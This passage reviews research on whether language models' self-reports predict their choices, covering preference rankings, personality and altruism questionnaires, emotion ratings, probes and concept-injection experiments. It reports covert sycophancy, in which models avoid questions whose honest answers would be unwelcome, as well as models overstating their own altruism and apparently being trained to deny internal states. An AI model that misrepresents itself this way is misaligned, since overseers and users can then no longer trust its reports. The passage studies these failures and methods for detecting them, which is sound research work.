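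When models had to pick a side both in stating their preferences and in resolving dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation with the forced decisions rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

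An invented model with three values shows how this can happen. The researchers ask it to compare each pair of values in ten different wordings. In four wordings, it firmly prefers truthfulness to privacy, truthfulness to creativity, and privacy to creativity. In the other six, it has no preference, and if it must answer, it names whichever value comes first alphabetically.

When the model must choose, creativity wins 12 of its 20 comparisons, privacy wins 10 and truthfulness wins 8. The ranking reverses when the model can answer "depends" and only its firm choices are counted. Truthfulness then wins all 8 of its comparisons, privacy wins 4 of 8 and creativity wins none.

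The model also faces ten dilemmas for each pair of values. In nine, it leans slightly towards the value it firmly prefers in general. In the tenth, an unusual case, it is sure that the other value should win. If the model must choose every time, the slight leanings outnumber the exceptions. If it can answer "depends" whenever it only leans, the only choices left are the three exceptions, one from each pair.

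| Where the model may say "depends" | Stated ranking | Ranking from dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Creativity, privacy, truthfulness | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | −1 |
| When stating preferences | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | 1 |
| In both tasks | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | Creativity, privacy, truthfulness | −1 |

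The model's leanings are the same in every row. Only the permitted answers change, and with them the comparisons that count.

In the real study, between 48% and 100% of stated answers were neutral when models had the option. The high correlations therefore describe only the comparisons in which a model chose a side. The low correlations are also a misleading sign of inconsistency, because a model that answers "depends" both in the abstract and in the dilemma is being consistent. It makes more sense to report the correlation alongside how often a model is neutral in each task.

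Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's decisions match its ranking, and it made the match worse for Claude models.

### Tasks that models had to perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing choices with consequences. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to name one task from a pair and then start doing it.

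In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the tasks required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

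In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. A language model wrote the rest, called "leisure" questions, to fit texts that models had produced when told to write whatever they liked. Those texts were mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations.

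Wang and colleagues report the strength of preferences in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. An option rated d points above another wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type of question was typically over 600 points, so the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. A question lost about 310 points if an honest answer would be unwelcome, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user.

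The last experiment used work tasks from different industries. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work to real estate and retail. They agreed with each other less about industries than about types of question, with a typical correlation between two models' preferences of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

The researchers measured each model's consistency by looking for cycles, in which it chose A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles. But the order of the options also strongly influenced many models' choices. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest order effects, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and was no longer detectable for work tasks.

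These checks show consistency within an experiment but don't establish that preferences are stable in every setting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that models can adopt characters with radically different preferences.

It is also unclear whether doing a task gives a model a stake in the choice. Converting 160 temperatures takes a person time and patience, but nobody has shown that it burdens a model in any comparable way. Requiring the model to do the chosen task still improves on a hypothetical question, because the choice determines what the model does next. Wang and colleagues did not separately ask the models what kinds of task they preferred, so the study cannot show whether the models would have described these preferences correctly.

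### Advice follows preferences, but effort mostly does not

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured stated preferences and choices in separate conversations. Five unnamed frontier models said which of two potential donation recipients they preferred, for every pair among 72 recipients. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The direct rankings and the rankings from the pairwise comparisons had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

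These preferences predicted the models' advice very well. The correlation between preference and advice was 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to give to, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. When refusing to advise on favoured recipients, three of the models nearly always said the donation was a personal decision. For the least favoured, they gave that reason only 51–61% of the time and appealed more often to neutrality.

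The close match is less surprising than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The pairwise advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. Similarly, in the Choosing Activities task from *Value Leakage*, models' ratings of activities predicted which ones they picked when the picks were supposed to be random.

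Slama and colleagues then tested whether models worked better for recipients they liked. A user entered a competition and promised to donate the winnings to a given recipient, and the model had to answer reading questions correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate when a favoured recipient would benefit, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Longer tasks that required tools showed no detectable effect, though the test was too small to rule out a slight one.

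In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same effect in writing, where quality can vary more. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the incentive.

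Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Yet an appeal to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could write better and the judges could tell the difference. The models also responded to the sponsor, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking does not show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their comparison is limited because in three of the four kinds of outcome even the low-ranked options saved lives, so a model might have no reason to write worse for any of them. Still, anyone who predicted from "I prefer A to B" that the model would work harder for A would usually be wrong.

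Stated preferences can also fail to predict choices between outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict what they would do in the final round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the models would earn for themselves.

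### Personality questionnaires and specific intentions

Personality traits are broader than preferences, and psychologists often measure them with questionnaires. The most widely used cover the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models one of these questionnaires and another on self-control. Models trained to follow instructions gave steadier answers than models without this training, and described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

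Twelve of the instruction-trained models then took tests of risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, the accuracy and consistency of their confidence, and how often they gave in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in.

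The 52% figure shows mainly that human personality research is a poor guide to models, since a link in the opposite direction from the human one could still help predict behaviour. The test was also demanding. For each model, the researchers checked whether small changes in its self-ratings, produced by different settings and prompts, went with changes in its behaviour, so a model that always described itself as cautious and always was cautious would give them almost nothing to correlate.

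Several of the same researchers revisited the question in June 2026 in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that even in people, broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. Questions about a specific intention predict actions better. "I intend to flip cards carefully in this game" names the behaviour the researchers will measure, whereas "I see myself as someone who is cautious" could apply to anything.

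They gave 11 models both kinds of question, followed by the same four kinds of task. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, Big Five answers correlated at most 0.07 with behaviour on the three tasks other than word associations. Answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 on those tasks, which is within the range found in people. The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation. The table shows the results for the specific questions, and its last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

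| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging and updating confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to another opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For giving in, the link disappeared. The models' answers to the questions stayed fairly consistent (0.59), but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by priming. Each set of questions came in two versions; for example, one was about judging independently and the other about deferring when unsure. A model that had just read and rated one of these policies tended to adopt it, but in a new conversation it had no such text to follow.

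Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not restore the correlation for any model that had lost it.

The negative result for word associations is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training taught models to express unbiased intentions while leaving their associations in place. However, the analysis seems to reverse the sign of the behaviour score between the two versions of the questions. If so, a model that endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly would show a negative correlation even if its bias never changed.

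### Three measures of altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models with each other instead of each model with itself under different settings. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest, chose between a selfish and an unselfish option in 17 scenarios, and rated their agreement with 15 statements about their own altruism.

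| Measure | Average | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, from −1 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Self-rating, converted to a percentage | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Unselfish choices | 65.6% | – |

Neither correlation was statistically significant. With only 24 models, the correlation between self-ratings and choices could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.66, so a useful relationship is still possible. The word-sorting score mainly shows that the models know what "generous" means.

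Andric concludes that models overstate their altruism by about 12 percentage points, and that 18 of the 24 do so by more than 5 points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing unselfishly 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose unselfishly 85% of the time.

These percentages do not measure the same thing. The average self-rating was 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which becomes (5.65 − 1)/6, or 77.5%. But a model that mostly agrees with statements about being helpful is not predicting that it will make the unselfish choice 77.5% of the time. The models were also choosing what to advise a friend, such as whether to donate all of $100 or keep it, or whether to swim out to a drowning stranger. An altruist might reasonably tell a friend to wait for help. Andric acknowledges that this framing changes what the test measures, and recommends asking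 models to predict their own behaviour in the domain being tested. The subtraction would be meaningful if models had predicted how often they would choose the unselfish option in these 17 scenarios.

### Agreement within one conversation

Across these studies, a model's statements predict its choices best when the question describes nearly the same decision the model will later make. They predict less well when someone has to infer the decision from a broad trait, or infer effort from a preference between outcomes. The behaviour must also be steady enough to predict. If a few earlier sentences change how readily a model gives in, no single description of that tendency can be accurate in every context.

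Putting the statement and the choice in one conversation raises agreement between them but makes that agreement weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each prompt when they used models through a web page, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. This tendency could make a prior statement useful for steering a model, but it makes a safety test within one conversation risky. A model that has just said it will judge independently may do so in the test, yet give in as usual to a customer who has not first asked how it will judge.

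Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing a model's answers in the conversation with their opposites. If its behaviour follows the replacements, the earlier agreement came at least partly from consistency with the text. If it keeps behaving as its original answers described, those answers reflected something independent of the conversation.

That would still leave open how the model came to give them. As with the hiring assistant's bets, the same tendency could lead the model both to recommend a charity and to call it its favourite. The model could also be relying on general knowledge about AI models, since those in Wang and colleagues' study had similar tastes. Asking the same questions about AI agents in general, as *Strangers to Themselves* did, would help test this, particularly for preferences on which the model differs from most others.

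## Why words and choices disagree, and what a model's internals add

What a model says about itself can differ from what it does for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Different training could make a model more candid if earlier training taught it to deny its biases, but rewarding candour would change little if information about those biases never reaches its verbal answers.

Four explanations cover most of the disagreements that researchers have found. They make different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart, although more than one may apply to the same model.

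| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The information never reaches the verbal answer | Choices or internal activity contain information that the answers lack, even when the model has no reason to hide it | The answers become accurate once someone removes a reason to deny |
| The model has a belief but fails to turn it into action | Acting on the belief would earn more than the model's own choices do | Acting on the belief would earn no more |
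| The question does not measure what it names | Answers are related to other things as closely as to the thing in the question | Answers follow the thing in the question and little else |
| Training rewards denial or flattering answers | Weakening the trained tendency adds many true admissions and few false ones | True and false admissions rise together |

### Information that choices use and answers lack

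In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found a stage of training at which a model followed preferences it could hardly describe. Using Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, they repeated the experiment in which GPT-4o learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters with random preferences, and they saved copies of the models during training. In an early copy of the 32-billion-weight model, the preferences behind its choices correlated 0.82 with the planted ones, but its reported preferences correlated only 0.25 with those behind its choices. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had been trained only on choices.

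Trained denial is unlikely to explain the early gap, because this training didn't reward the model for hiding a character's preferences about washing machines. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so it can't explain the improvement.

The model did change where it stored the preferences. Text passes through a model's layers in order. When the researchers removed the newly trained weights a few layers at a time, the later copy's choices and reports responded five or six layers earlier than the early copy's. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the layers that put things into words. They tested this on the 14-billion-weight model, which never learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate.

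A model may also be able to reach the information through written reasoning. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter model did not show the same early failure when it could reason before reporting, perhaps because it could try out some choices in writing.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a similar gap in models not trained for the task. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played three games with hidden information: a repeated game against an opponent with fixed habits, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts from a model's internal activity just before it moved, and separately asked the model about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on four of the five hidden facts, all except the secret word, for which the researchers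 had to use a cruder probe.

The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes could have been computing the hidden facts themselves. To check, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It came close to the probes only at estimating how often the opponent chose each move, which takes little more than counting. On facts that required more calculation, it did barely better than chance, so the models must have done some of the calculation. Even so, the information a probe reads from a model may not be what the model believes.

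### Beliefs that would have earned more

The strategic-play study also measured how much the models lost by not acting on this information. Suppose move A scores 3 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while move B scores 6 and 4. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 points and B averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, so the model should play B. The same is true whenever the model puts the opponent's chance of playing A above about 57%, so a rough belief is often enough to find the better move.

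In the repeated game, always making the best move according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, this strategy would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true habits. Llama's own play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The models also failed to make full use of the estimates they gave in words.

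Part of the reason was that Llama favoured the label A, regardless of the opponent. It often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when that move was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Llama still favoured A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

When the researchers put the probe's estimate of the models' belief about the opponent into the prompt, the models' moves changed considerably but did not consistently earn more. Pushing a model's internal activity towards a different belief had only a modest effect. In the repeated game, it shifted play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may capture only part of the representation a model uses to choose its moves.

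The models in these games had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through a calculation first. The gap was smaller among newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two possible moves but reopened in games with three. Under this explanation, a model can make a good estimate and still choose a bad move, so its choices shouldn't always be trusted over its words.

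### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

Researchers often ask a model to rate its own state with a number. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with internal activity in eight models of 1 to 27 billion weights. Martorell and Bianchi ran 100 conversations of ten turns with each model. After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question and answer so that they could not affect later turns.

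To build a probe for happiness, the researchers recorded a model's activity while it followed instructions to act happy or sad, and took the difference between the two. They built the other three probes the same way. They read each probe twice, first over the model's last reply before the question and then just before it gave its number. The names of the states refer to these patterns of activity, and they take no position on whether models feel anything.

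Ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. The earlier probe reading had a reliable positive relationship with the ratings in a minority of cases, where it accounted for an average of 2.0% of their variation. The later reading had a reliable relationship in more cases and accounted for 13.6%. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for those states fell.

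A rating question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much.

The ratings were also unspecific. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, where chance would give 8. A finer comparison, though, found that ratings were slightly more closely related to the right probe. A model's ratings of itself were almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant".

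The ratings were at least partly linked to the models' internal activity. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along the direction for a state, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the probe reading taken just before the answer may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. The probes may also detect the emotional tone of the text rather than a separate internal state.

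If a model works carelessly and then rates its focus at 8, the work and the rating may not contradict each other. The model did the work before the question changed its activity, and the rating is weak evidence about focus in particular.

### When training on words changes behaviour

Ratings can also miss a belief that shows up elsewhere. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues reported in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* that they had planted beliefs in ten open models. They trained each copy of a model on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each copy's reactions all reflected a single belief, either that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

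The copies then chose between written replies to new situations. On kinds of question the training had not covered, including direct self-descriptions, they chose replies that expressed the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The researchers also gave two of the models standard rating-scale questionnaires. The scores generally showed whether the belief was positive or negative, but mostly not which belief it was.

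The training also changed how the models handled factual questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, copies trained to think they were incapable assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as copies trained to think they were capable. But when "I don't know" was not an option, the two versions got almost the same number right. The "incapable" copies were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after being told an answer was wrong. Copies trained to think they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

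Simple imitation is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions contained the phrase "I don't know". But the link between a belief and a behaviour was not always specific. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the other two negative beliefs also raised abstention, by more than half as much as the "incapable" belief did.

These results make it risky to treat a model's words and its choices as independent evidence. Suppose a model reports that it is bad at chemistry and also skips chemistry questions, and that each of these is four times as likely if it is bad at chemistry as if it isn't. If the two are independent, together they are 16 times as likely, which would raise the probability that the model is bad at chemistry from 50% to 94%. If the same training produced both, the second adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near the 80% that either one alone would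 give.

Words and choices can also agree and both be wrong. Wu and colleagues' "incapable" copies described themselves as incapable and abstained accordingly, although they had the same knowledge as the "capable" ones. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, such a model could look consistent while handing over questions it would have got right. Researchers would need to measure its ability separately to notice this. A developer who trains a model to talk about itself more modestly should check whether it now answers fewer questions.

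### Denial across 115 models

Training might also make a model deny things about itself. One possible sign is that models predict better behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, looked for trained denial in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model named a writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then described and rated what it had been like to write.

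Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of opening replies and denied having experiences in 18.0% of final ones. The rates varied widely between developers. Qwen 3.5 models made these denials in 82–95% of replies at both points, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of opening replies and denied having experiences in 85% of final ones.

DeTure concludes that developers are training models to misrepresent themselves. Differences this large between developers suggest that training matters, but DeTure examined only the models' replies and did not compare any model before and after a particular kind of training. Also, 84 of the 115 models denied in no more than a quarter of their replies at either point. Another language model labelled the replies and humans checked a sample, but DeTure acknowledges that "this is genuinely uncertain" can get the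 same label as a flat denial.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows which denials are false. A model that reliably chooses one prompt over another has a preference in the economist's sense, but it could still be right when it says that it enjoys nothing. The benchmark gives a model a worse score for denying either a preference or enjoyment, whether or not the denial is true.

Two further findings have simpler explanations than DeTure's. Models that denied preferences at the start denied experiences at the end in 52–63% of conversations, compared with 10–16% for the others. A few models that deny almost every time could produce much of this difference, and models tend to stay consistent with what they said earlier in a conversation. By the study's own classification, only 30.8% of the prompts chosen after a denial were about consciousness, compared with 53.2% of the rest. This counts against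 DeTure's argument that models prone to denial still write about consciousness in disguise, through themes such as thresholds and archives.

### Giving a model something to notice

To find out whether training makes models deny something true, researchers need an internal state that they can verify. Concept injection provides one. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

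h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal activity, v is the pattern for the concept, and α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones made the model incoherent. In one trial with "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the pattern was influencing its words despite the denial.

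The same injections did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the explanation that an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes. But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still mislead. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on this earlier activity, which Lindsey had altered.

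*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used concept injection to test whether trained denial hides what a model could report. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers removed a direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusals. Its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%. If the change had only made the model more agreeable, false reports should have risen about as much as true ones.

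This is the best causal evidence that training can make a model deny something it has information about. It also shows that a denial can be very weak evidence. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" from the ordinary model lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 47%. With the refusal direction removed, a "no" lowers it to 28%, and a "yes" raises it to 90%.

Training also seems to create the ability to detect injections. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection in roughly 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of its training. It could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training may therefore make a "yes" meaningful while causing models to say "no" too often. Nobody has yet shown that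 removing the refusal direction would make a model admit an ordinary bias, such as favouring some job applicants.

### Why accuracy cannot show introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. Tests can fail this condition without anyone noticing. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), models learned to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels just as well from the input words. Concept injection meets the first condition because nothing in the prompt reveals the injected pattern.

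The second condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation, such as "my normal processing has changed", that is about another internal state. Being caused by an internal state is not enough, since everything a model writes is caused by one. For example, a model uses its internal activity when it judges a film review to be positive, but this is not introspection.

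To see what models detect during injection, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, adding lines that told the model it was obsessed with a topic such as olives and had to bring it up. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected real injections with very few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. The test was slightly unfair because the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and neither was right.

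The researchers therefore added a third option for a change made through the text. Llama's answers were close to chance and leaned towards injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injections from changes made through the text. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude Opus 4.1, since only Anthropic can inject patterns into it. They do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

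Even a perfect score on the three-way test would not satisfy the second condition. Suppose injections make a layer's activity unusually large, and a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the activity passes a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the activity as a state of the model.

The same problem affects choices. A model could decline a question whenever the probability of its best answer fell below 0.6. It would decline mostly when it was likely to be wrong and would do well in an opt-out game, but it need not represent its own uncertainty. Perner raised a similar objection to the studies of animals. A behavioural test can avoid the problem of models repeating phrases from their training text, but accuracy alone can't show second-order computation.

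Singh and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the two accounts predict different results. For example, researchers could make the activity unusually large without an injection, and inject a pattern without making the activity large. A detector of large activity would give the wrong answer both times. The evidence would also be stronger if the model used the same signal for other purposes, such as deciding when to express doubt.

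This strict standard matters for claims about introspection, but it matters much less to someone who only needs accurate reports. A threshold rule that reliably revealed a hiring assistant's bias would still be useful.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma detects an injected concept. Some components shortly after the layer where the concept is injected respond to it and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Different concepts activate different early components, but these act on many of the same later ones. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the model.

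Detection is more complex than a push towards "yes". If it depended on a single direction, at most one of two opposite pushes to the model's activity could trigger it. But among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both pushes triggered it 23.3% of the time. However, a mechanism that detects a disturbance and switches off a default "no" could still produce accurate reports without second-order computation.

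### Whether a choice and its description share a cause

A report can be accurate by coincidence, or because the model has learned a fact about itself separately from the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a single internal cause that produces both the choice and its description. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, using the same choices for one new character within each pair. They attached one adapter to the early copy of Qwen3 32B, which chose well but reported badly, and the other to the later copy, which did both well.

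They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. Each task gives a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the same parts contribute in the same proportions, and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. If the three parts of a hypothetical adapter contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choices and 2, 1 and 0 to reports, the similarity is 0.99. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 3 to reports, it is 0.10.

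The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. As a causal check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

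Researchers can calculate this measure without knowing whether a report is true, which would be valuable for claims nobody can check. It isn't yet good enough to judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later copy, so this comparison cannot separate accurate reporting from the effects of longer training.

A shared cause would not prove self-knowledge either, since a bias can also affect a bet about that bias, as with the hiring assistant. This is less likely in Atkinson's experiment, because the model had to report a number for each named attribute and could not repeat its choice.

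Some models that reported their preferences accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models may be right about their preferences for reasons unrelated to what drives their choices. Researchers could test this by training a model further to change its choices. Its reports should then change too if they depend on what drives its choices, but a separately learned description could stay the same and become false.
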